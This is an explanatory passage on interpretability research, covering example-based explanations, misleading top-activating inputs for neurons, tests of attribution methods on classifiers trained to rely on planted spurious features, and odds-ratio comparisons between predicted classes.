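In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects explanations. They define class outliers as training cases with high loss, which are often ambiguous even to people. They trained one classifier to tell pictures of dogs from those of fish and another to detect spam in text messages, and compared four ways of ranking training cases. The first was influence functions. The second, datamodels, trains many models on random parts of the training data to estimate how much each case contributes. The third, TraceIn, adds up the effects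 of a case's updates during training. The fourth, relative influence, modifies influence functions to penalise cases with a large effect on the model overall.

With the first three methods, the same few images appeared in the explanations of many different predictions, and these images usually had a high loss. We learn little about a prediction from an ambiguous image that is also used to explain hundreds of others. Relative influence largely avoided this repetition. With two examples per explanation, it used almost four times as many different training images as influence functions did, and those images were more similar to the input.

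But relative influence was worse than influence functions at revealing rules the classifier had learned. Nematov and colleagues relabelled some of the text messages according to their own rules, for example that every message in French was spam, and confirmed that the classifier had learned them. They then counted how many examples in each explanation fell under the relevant rule, whether their labels followed it or broke it. With ten examples per explanation, the share was 82% for influence functions and 30% for relative influence. Messages covered by the rule often had a high loss, especially the few that broke it, so the penalty removed examples that would have revealed the rule. They therefore advise against discarding outliers altogether, since outliers can help to explain similarly ambiguous inputs.

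### The highest-scoring inputs

Another approach is to run a classifier on a large collection of inputs and show those that score highest for a class. Researchers do the same with a single unit inside a network, often called a neuron, by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the top ten inputs share a feature, this suggests that the class score or the neuron responds to that feature.

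The highest-scoring examples depend on the collection they are drawn from. Suppose an email filter's score simply rises with the number of links in a message. The ten highest-scoring messages may all be industry newsletters in an office inbox, or hotel confirmations in a traveller's inbox. Neither list shows that the filter responds to links, and neither includes the messages near the threshold, where a small change could alter the predicted class.

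In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. They searched three datasets for the text that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, using the same unchanged model each time. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences prepared for a question-answering task, the top ones began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

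To find out how common this was, the researchers added 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers, the last layer's values at a marker that opens the sentence, and treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. Two annotators then looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others contained the top sentences for one of 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons), and 29 sets contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top scorers or random.

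| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

The patterns were real in that they rarely appeared in random sentences. But they differed between datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four. The result for random directions is an equal problem for interpreting neurons from their top sentences. If an arbitrary combination of neurons produces a convincing pattern as often as a single neuron does, finding a pattern is no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

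Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three explanations. The first is that each dataset contains only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from the 768 numbers BERT produced for it, so the top sentences in different datasets come from different regions of BERT's internal space.

The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If a question about a song happens to score highest on some neuron, other questions about songs will score nearly as high, and the list will seem to be about songs even if the neuron doesn't track songs in general. Unusual sentences add to the problem. In the Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. These sentences resemble the class outliers that recur in influence rankings. They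 can't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. Some annotators found about three times as many patterns per set as others.

The study did find some patterns that held in every dataset. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. A steady trend in all four would almost never arise by chance, so some neurons do respond to something general, but a list of ten sentences is a poor way to find it.

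### What later research on neurons changes

Results like these helped turn researchers away from studying single neurons. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. Many researchers instead trained sparse autoencoders, like the one in the GPT-2 experiment, to break a model's activity into parts that are easier to understand.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a preliminary survey of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated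 that roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

Some neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things turned out to respond to something people had overlooked. A famous neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that cats and cars share. A Qwen neuron that responds to the Titanic also appeared to respond to unrelated things, but it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. Cammarata's tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

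In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for a question about a password-cracking tool and another about who wrote one of the Gospels. Someone who saw only those two inputs would struggle to connect them, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

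These results weaken the conclusion that neurons are too tangled to interpret, but not everyone accepts the stronger claims. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands below 0.01%. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a single prediction may also depend on far more neurons than anyone can read about. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

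The warning about datasets still holds. The newer studies don't repeat the BERT experiment, and they examine a different kind of unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers that make up BERT's final representation of a sentence, while the recent work studies neurons that are hidden units in intermediate steps of much newer models. The Titanic and John examples also support part of the warning, because they show that the inputs that activate a neuron can give the wrong idea of what it does.

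Strong activations do seem to be the right place to look. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in another Qwen model have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest, but some mixed unrelated roles. However, the top 3% of 200,000 cases is 6,000, and a list of ten shows only the most extreme. Anyone who forms a hypothesis from such a list should test it on a different dataset, as advised in 2021, and also look at less extreme activations.

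### Where examples help

Examples can help people judge whether a prediction is correct. Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject ResNet-34's labels. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence, along with a short definition and three random training images of the predicted class. Some also saw a heat map or the three nearest neighbours. The images included some the network had classified correctly, some it had misclassified and some the researchers had altered to fool it.

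| Additional information | Correct decisions, everyday photographs | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation are attribution methods. A separate program, which did not use the classifier, made the heat map of the most prominent object. But on everyday photographs, the researchers found no significant difference between this map and the two attribution maps. Nearest neighbours did significantly better than GradCAM and the map of the most prominent object. In a smaller study, 11 AI experts also found the neighbours more useful than GradCAM.

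On dog breeds, however, people who saw the neighbours did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation, possibly because many breeds look alike and three photographs of the wrong breed can still seem to match. Neighbours are more useful when the viewer knows the classes well enough to notice a mismatch. Even then, they help the viewer judge whether the label is right, which a person can do correctly without knowing which feature the network used.

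Highlighting parts of neighbours can make them more informative. In Kenny and colleagues' user study, highlighted examples helped people judge more accurately whether an ambiguous prediction was correct, but the same kind of examples without highlights did not.

Developers can use influential cases to find errors in training data, as Koh and Liang did. The ambiguous cases that spoil explanations of individual predictions are often the ones developers would most want to inspect. Lists of top-scoring inputs also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by reading the passages that activated them most, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

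Examples can also suggest features that an attribution method cannot represent. Someone who sees ten brownish photographs labelled "retro" can easily notice the sepia tone that LIME misses, then change the colours to test whether it affects the prediction.

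## Testing explanations on classifiers built to rely on a known feature

Nobody has a list of the features that drive an ordinary trained classifier's predictions, so it is hard to check whether an explanation of them is right. Researchers get around this by building classifiers with a known fault. They plant a feature by choosing or altering the training data so that the feature predicts the label although it has nothing to do with the task. They then train a classifier on this data and confirm that it relies on the feature. An explanation of its predictions should cite the planted feature.

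A thorough test also needs a second classifier that ignores the feature. A method that highlights every hospital tag in an X-ray would score perfectly on a classifier that relies on tags, and only testing it on the second classifier would reveal that it is useless.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with LIME, their method of removing parts of an input and fitting a linear model to the classifier's resulting scores. They trained a wolf-or-husky classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

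The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

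| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

This is a large change, but snow was easy to suspect, since both errors pointed to it and 12 students had already thought of it. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the other 13 might have worked it out on a second look. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that ignored snow, so it couldn't show whether LIME's explanations would have led students to wrongly conclude that such a classifier relied on it.

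### Data staining

An experiment with students tests both the explanation and its reader. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) tested explanation methods without human readers. They picked two words at random and gave every training review that contained both words the same label, whatever the reviewer thought of the product. They chose the label that was less common among those reviews, so the planted rule would go against the natural pattern. In their illustration, a classifier learns that reviews about cotton candy are positive, so it wrongly labels "This cotton candy ruined my day" as positive.

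Before testing any explanations, the researchers checked that the classifier followed the planted rule in at least 90% of new reviews containing both words. The average was 95%. They then explained predictions for reviews whose labels the rule had reversed and counted how many of the two planted words appeared among the method's top-ranked words. If a method's top three words were "ruined", "candy" and "day", it would score 1/2.

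Sippy and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with a simple method that ranks each word by how much the output changes when that word is removed. The simple method was the best or among the best on most of the complex classifiers, though LIME and SHAP beat it on decision trees. This surprised the researchers because the rule built into the classifiers depends on two words together, while the simple method considers words one at a time. But a rule that requires both words stops applying when either is removed, so the simple method can find both. It would do worse on a rule that requires only one of the two, such as a mail filter that flags any message with a link or an attachment.

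### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Shortcuts in medical images have made testing explanations more urgent. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built classifiers with this kind of fault to test whether an engineer who did not know about the fault could find it with the usual explanation methods.

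The main task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of the pre-puberty class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the model had put in some other class. The spurious score is the chance that this moves an image into the class aligned with the signal, here pre-puberty:

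$$P(\text{prediction with signal} = \text{aligned class} \mid \text{prediction without signal} \neq \text{aligned class}).$$

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as "spurious". A "normal" model had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

The researchers then compared heat maps from the two kinds of model, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

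- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's heat map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure covers signals that the user doesn't know about. It compares the two models' heat maps for images without the tag. A high value is bad, because the faulty model then looks just like the sound one.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heat maps for tagged images. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal tag-only map. High values are bad, because the normal model then appears to use a tag that it ignores.

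The table shows the results for hand X-rays with the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
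| False alarm, between models | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The methods highlight the tag when the model relies on it, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. But similarities are still 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models, which ignore the tag. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, similarity was higher for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). A highlighted tag in a single heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. Control classifiers are valuable for this reason, and researchers who audited melanoma classifiers in 2026 also used them.

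The similarity measure treats two blank areas as identical, so a mostly blank heat map can score as similar to the tag-only map without highlighting the tag. The gap in scores between spurious and normal models is therefore more informative than either score alone.

The evidence about unknown signals is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern values are only 0.35 to 0.39, so the faulty model's heat maps did differ from the sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods gave no warning. The measure alone doesn't prove this, but they may well be right in practice, because an engineer usually has no sound model to compare with, and a difference in heat maps doesn't show what is wrong.

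The blurred background was harder still to show with heat maps. Even on images that contained the blur, the spurious model's heat maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 to the correct explanation. A heat map can mark a tag in one corner much more easily than it can show that everything behind the hand is slightly out of focus.

### Asking about a named concept

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for image classifiers. TCAV measures how sensitive a classifier's prediction of a class is to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes for the class "zebra".

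The user collects images that show the concept and a random set of other images. A program runs both sets through the network, records the internal activity at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction at right angles to the boundary, v, points towards "more striped". For each zebra image x, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score:

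$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

where a(x) is the layer's activity and h is the zebra score as a function of that activity. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If this is true of 90 images in 100, the score is 0.9. Any set of pictures will produce some direction, even a meaningless one, so the program repeats the calculation with many random sets and discards concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

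Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions printed on them. To find out whether a network used the picture or the caption, they tested it on photographs without captions. TCAV's scores closely matched the results. The researchers also showed heat maps from these networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

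In the X-ray experiments, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them. It also produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But when they tested only for the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores for the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. TCAV also failed to detect the blur, even when they tested for it.

Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, had a similar weakness. Given a tagged X-ray, they ranked more tagged training images near the top if the model relied on the tag. To discover this reliance, an engineer would have to choose a tagged X-ray and notice that many of the top images were also tagged. Worse, such rankings are commonly checked by the share of top images from the same class as the input, and this share rose when the model was faulty.

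### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

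| Explanation | Normal model, not informed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, not informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed people who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. The other explanations had some value, since without a warning, people who saw any kind of explanation gave the faulty model a 3, compared with 4 from people who saw none. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential images led people to give the sound model a 3 as well. TCAV has an advantage with informed users because the tag can appear by name in its results, although someone must first think to test for it.

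The students in the wolf experiment did far better, perhaps because their task was different. They had seen two revealing mistakes, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Participants in the dog-breed study judged the model overall, so they could notice something odd in a heat map and still think the model was good enough.

### Planted words

Some methods did better on the text version of the test. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) opens with a sentence from a film review that contains the word "eastwood". Of four attribution methods, one gave the word the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest and one put it in between.

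To find out which explanation methods to trust, researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in film reviews and in online comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest, one invented word always meant one label and a second invented word always meant the other. In the second, these words determined the label only if a third invented word was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two invented words came first.

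The researchers required a model trained on the altered data to get nearly every planted example right, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. They also required a model trained on the original data to do no better than chance on the same examples, and it got 50%. The planted words were therefore both sufficient and necessary for high accuracy on those examples.

Precision here is the share of a method's k top-ranked words that were planted, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. The results below are for BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time) on short film reviews.

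| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

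For BERT, the size of the gradient identified the words the classifier was built to rely on almost perfectly. For the LSTM, it found the word when the feature was a single word, but usually found only one word when the feature was a pair. In the toxicity data, a reader would have to go an average of 13 places down the ranking to find both words of an ordered pair, and 26 places to find a word and its context. A gradient consists of many numbers for each word, and averaging these numbers instead of measuring their overall size reduced the method's precision on BERT from about 0.99 to about 0.4.

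Bastings and colleagues therefore advise testing methods on the same kind of model and shortcut they are expected to face. Their experiment is easier than the X-ray experiment in two ways. Every test example contained the planted words, so the experiment didn't test signals that are missing from the inputs. They also didn't examine the attributions of models that ignored the words, so false alarms couldn't lower a method's score. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some methods are more prone to false alarms than others.

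### Newer methods in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods describe the suspected feature in words, so the user doesn't have to interpret a heat map or choose a concept in advance. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 130 image models for testing such methods. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for some attribute. A bird model, for example, might give its full score only when the bird is on a beach. Because the researchers wrote the rule themselves, they don't have to check what training produced.

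The agent, based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guesses which attribute matters and tests the guess on generated and edited images. It then predicts which new images will score high or low and starts again if the predictions fail. It predicted the models' behaviour better than an agent without this check and better than a method that only describes the highest-scoring images. The descriptions themselves improved moderately. In one set of comparisons, a language model judge chose the agent's description over a rival's about 60% of the time.

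The agent still struggled with some rules that had two attributes. It found both attributes in 80% of cases when the model required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only 20% when either one was enough. Li and colleagues think that in the second case it stopped looking after finding one. There were only five models of each kind, so these percentages are rough. The agent also did worse when the planted attribute was unexpected, as with an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. This may be because it starts from plausible guesses and takes longer to reach unlikely ones.

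In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used sounds that naturally occur together. They trained one classifier on applause clips that also contained laughter and another on applause without laughter, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds. To check whether a classifier had learned to rely on the extra sound, they compared its performance on clips with and without it. For the classifier trained on pouring liquid with a woman speaking, average recall, a measure of correct classification, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the speech was absent.

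The method finds the moments of audio that matter most to each prediction, has six audio-language models describe them, and has another language model look for recurring descriptions. Four of the five classifiers had learned their shortcuts. The method clearly named three of these, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the classifier trained on birds with wind, it gave only "continuous sound". The classifier trained on dogs with ticking clocks had not learned to rely on the clock, and the method correctly didn't mention one.

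This is good evidence that a method can name a shortcut without a hint from the user. But only the dog classifier really tested for false alarms, since the clips used to train the clean classifiers didn't contain the extra sound. The method also reported "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, which the researchers attribute to mistakes by the audio-language models. An engineer who didn't already know the shortcut would have to investigate these descriptions too.

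Other researchers have varied the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces a prediction to regions of the training images. The researchers raised the share of dog training images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. When they put the patch on pictures of ships, the share of credit that went to the patch rose as the patch became more common in training. A gradual test is closer to real data, in which shortcuts are rarely perfect.

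TCAV has done less well in a recent comparison. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) hid concepts in images and measured how much the model's predicted probability changed. The rank correlation between these changes and TCAV's scores was only 0.19 to 0.32 for photographs of faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for everyday scenes. The two needn't agree, because TCAV measures the response to a small change inside the model rather than to removing the concept, but this makes TCAV an unreliable guide to what would happen without the concept. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison could favour their own method, which also hides concepts.

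Newer methods are better at suggesting features that the user hadn't thought of. The studies of these methods used different models, data and scoring from the X-ray experiments, so they don't show how much better the methods would do in those experiments.

### When the classifier learns a different rule

A planted feature can test an explanation only if the classifier uses it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs, even when every cab in the training data had the correct caption. An explanation that cited the caption would have been wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by changing some labels so that the original features no longer predict them well. A model then has to use the planted feature to achieve high accuracy.

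A classifier may also learn something that usually accompanies the planted feature. The wolf classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as snow, and the evaluators accepted "background" as a correct answer. In data staining, a classifier might rely on a word that always appears with one of the planted words. Its predictions would match the rule, but the test would penalise an explanation that correctly named that word. Sippy and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random words so that the effects of such coincidences would tend to average out. They recommend using the scores to compare methods, not as absolute measures of faithfulness.

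A spurious score above 0.85 shows that adding the tag usually changes the prediction, but a classifier that passes the check may still use other features, such as the bones. The ideal heat map highlights only the tag, so scoring explanations against it could penalise one that correctly attributes part of the prediction to the bones. Bastings and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by also testing examples in which the planted words contradicted the original label. The models' predictions still matched the planted words, and the results for the attribution methods were very similar.

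Planted features are often cruder than natural ones. An invented word has no other meaning, and a tag has sharp edges and a fixed position. *AttributionLab* (2023), which describes a fully synthetic test, defends such settings as a controlled way to test methods before use, although it acknowledges that they may look primitive compared with real data. That defence is reasonable, but failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a method that can't find an obvious planted tag is unlikely to find a subtle natural feature. Even a method that finds an invented word may miss a real shortcut. Bastings and colleagues mention classifiers of film reviews that largely ignored the text if it contained a rating like "3 out of 10". Each word in that phrase is common, and the shortcut works only if the words appear together and in the right order.

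## Comparing lists of predicted positive and predicted negative cases

Anyone who can run a classifier can collect inputs that it assigns to a class and inputs that it doesn't, and count how often a cited feature occurs in each group. This can be done with ordinary classifiers, which have no planted feature to check an explanation against.

*Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool from Uber that ranks features by how much their frequency differs between groups of predictions. In one example, a data scientist studied a classifier that predicted which of three horror writers wrote an excerpt. She selected excerpts that the classifier had confidently but wrongly attributed to H. P. Lovecraft. The most frequent word in them was "old", which Lovecraft also used heavily. The word may have misled the classifier, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such an explanation need not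 be causal.

### How to make the comparison

1. Choose a pool of inputs, record where they came from, and set some aside for a final check.
2. Run the classifier on the rest and split them by predicted class, whatever their true labels.
3. Draw a random sample from each side, or keep every case if there are few enough to examine.
4. List the candidate features, with a rule for deciding when each is present, and mark every case. People who do the marking should not know which side a case comes from.
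5. Fill in a two-by-two table for each feature.
6. Calculate how common the feature is on each side, and the odds ratio.
7. Repeat the counts for the most promising features on the cases set aside at the start.

The table has this form:

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | a | b |
| Predicted negative | c | d |

The feature's rate is a/(a + b) among predicted positives and c/(c + d) among predicted negatives. Its odds are the number of cases that have it divided by the number that don't, and the odds ratio compares the odds on the two sides:

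$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no association. A higher ratio means the feature is more common among the predicted positives, and a lower one means it is less common.

A program can do the marking if the features are simple enough. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write each candidate feature as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They held back 30% of their 5,000 examples and kept a feature only if its odds ratio was at least 1.5 in both the held-back examples and the rest.

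### The mail filter in numbers

Suppose someone runs the link-based mail filter on 1,000 messages, and it flags the 200 that contain a link.

| Feature | Among 200 predicted positives | Among 800 predicted negatives | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 180 (90%) | 720 (90%) | 1 |
| "free" | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 13.5 |
| Link | 200 (100%) | 0 (0%) | infinite |

Someone who reads only the flagged messages will probably suspect that "hi" drives the classifier's predictions, because nine in ten contain it. Reading the unflagged messages removes that suspicion, since nine in ten of those contain it too.

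Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, give a similar example with questions about pictures. The word "ducks" is common both in questions that a model gets right and in those it gets wrong, but "how" and "many" occur together only in those it gets wrong, which suggests that the model has trouble counting. Their program, PREMISE, searches for such combinations of words automatically. When they ran it on two real question-answering models, they found that both were weak on counting questions.

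The word "free" survives the comparison. Its odds are 120/80 = 1.5 among the flagged messages and 80/720 = 0.11 among the others, which gives the ratio of 13.5. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, report odds ratios with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precise the estimate is:

$$\exp\left(\ln \text{OR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}}\right).$$

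For "free", the interval runs from 9.4 to 19.5, so chance is not a plausible reason for the difference. But the filter ignores the word. Splitting the messages by whether they have a link makes this visible:

| | Flagged, with "free" | Flagged, without "free" |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a link | 120 of 120 | 80 of 80 |
| Messages without a link | 0 of 80 | 0 of 720 |

Comparing messages that share one feature but differ in the other shows that the link determines the prediction and "free" makes no difference. This check works only if someone has thought to mark which messages have links, and only if the pool includes messages with one feature but not the other.

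In real data, this comparison often leaves several candidate features. *EMFE* (2026) describes a classifier that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells from five measured features. Among infected cells, all five features differed significantly between the cells that the classifier caught and those that it missed. They also differed between correct and incorrect predictions among healthy cells. The researchers then shuffled the values of one feature at a time across cells to see how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the colour saturation of spots in the cell worsened predictions more than seven times as much as shuffling any other feature. Comparing the two groups would have correctly identified saturation as a candidate, but also four features that mattered far less.

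### How the pool changes the result

An odds ratio depends on the pool of texts as well as on the classifier. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, for texts written by a language model. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the texts that scored above 0.5, but in only 0.7% of all the texts. The researchers also tested a model they had trained on data with the most toxic texts filtered out. In its output, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word. The classifier was the same both times, so the rise came from the texts.

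It is also unclear how much of the association was a mistake. One of the researchers read 50 examples and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial services that detect hate speech, shows how a badly chosen pool of texts can make a feature's effect impossible to detect. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 harmless texts. But these 400 texts alone are not enough to test whether mentions of Jewish people drove the predictions. The test also needs texts about other groups, because all 400 are about Jewish people.

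The audit states that comparing groups requires correct labels and equally difficult texts about each group. If the texts about one group include more borderline cases, the classifier will make more errors on them even if it treats the groups alike. The auditors also swapped identity words in otherwise unchanged sentences. Google's service had very high error rates on texts about Muslims, but swapping in the words for Muslims did not raise its scores as much as the auditors expected. They suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors.

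### Sampling from each side

Predicted negatives often far outnumber predicted positives, so people may choose to compare equal numbers of each. Random sampling doesn't bias the odds ratio, but it does change other figures. In the full pool of 1,000 messages, the filter flags 120 of the 200 that contain "free", or 60%. If someone keeps all 200 flagged messages and a random 200 of the others, about 20 of those others will contain "free", so the filter will appear to flag 120 of 140 such messages, or 86%. The odds ratio is still (120/80)/(20/180) = 13.5. Medical researchers who compare patients with a separately chosen healthy group use odds ratios for the same reason.

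Random negatives may be too easy to tell apart from the positives, however. If most of the unflagged mail is short notes from friends, it will differ from the flagged mail in length, greeting, layout and much else. Hard negatives, which are chosen because they resemble the positives, leave fewer differences to consider.

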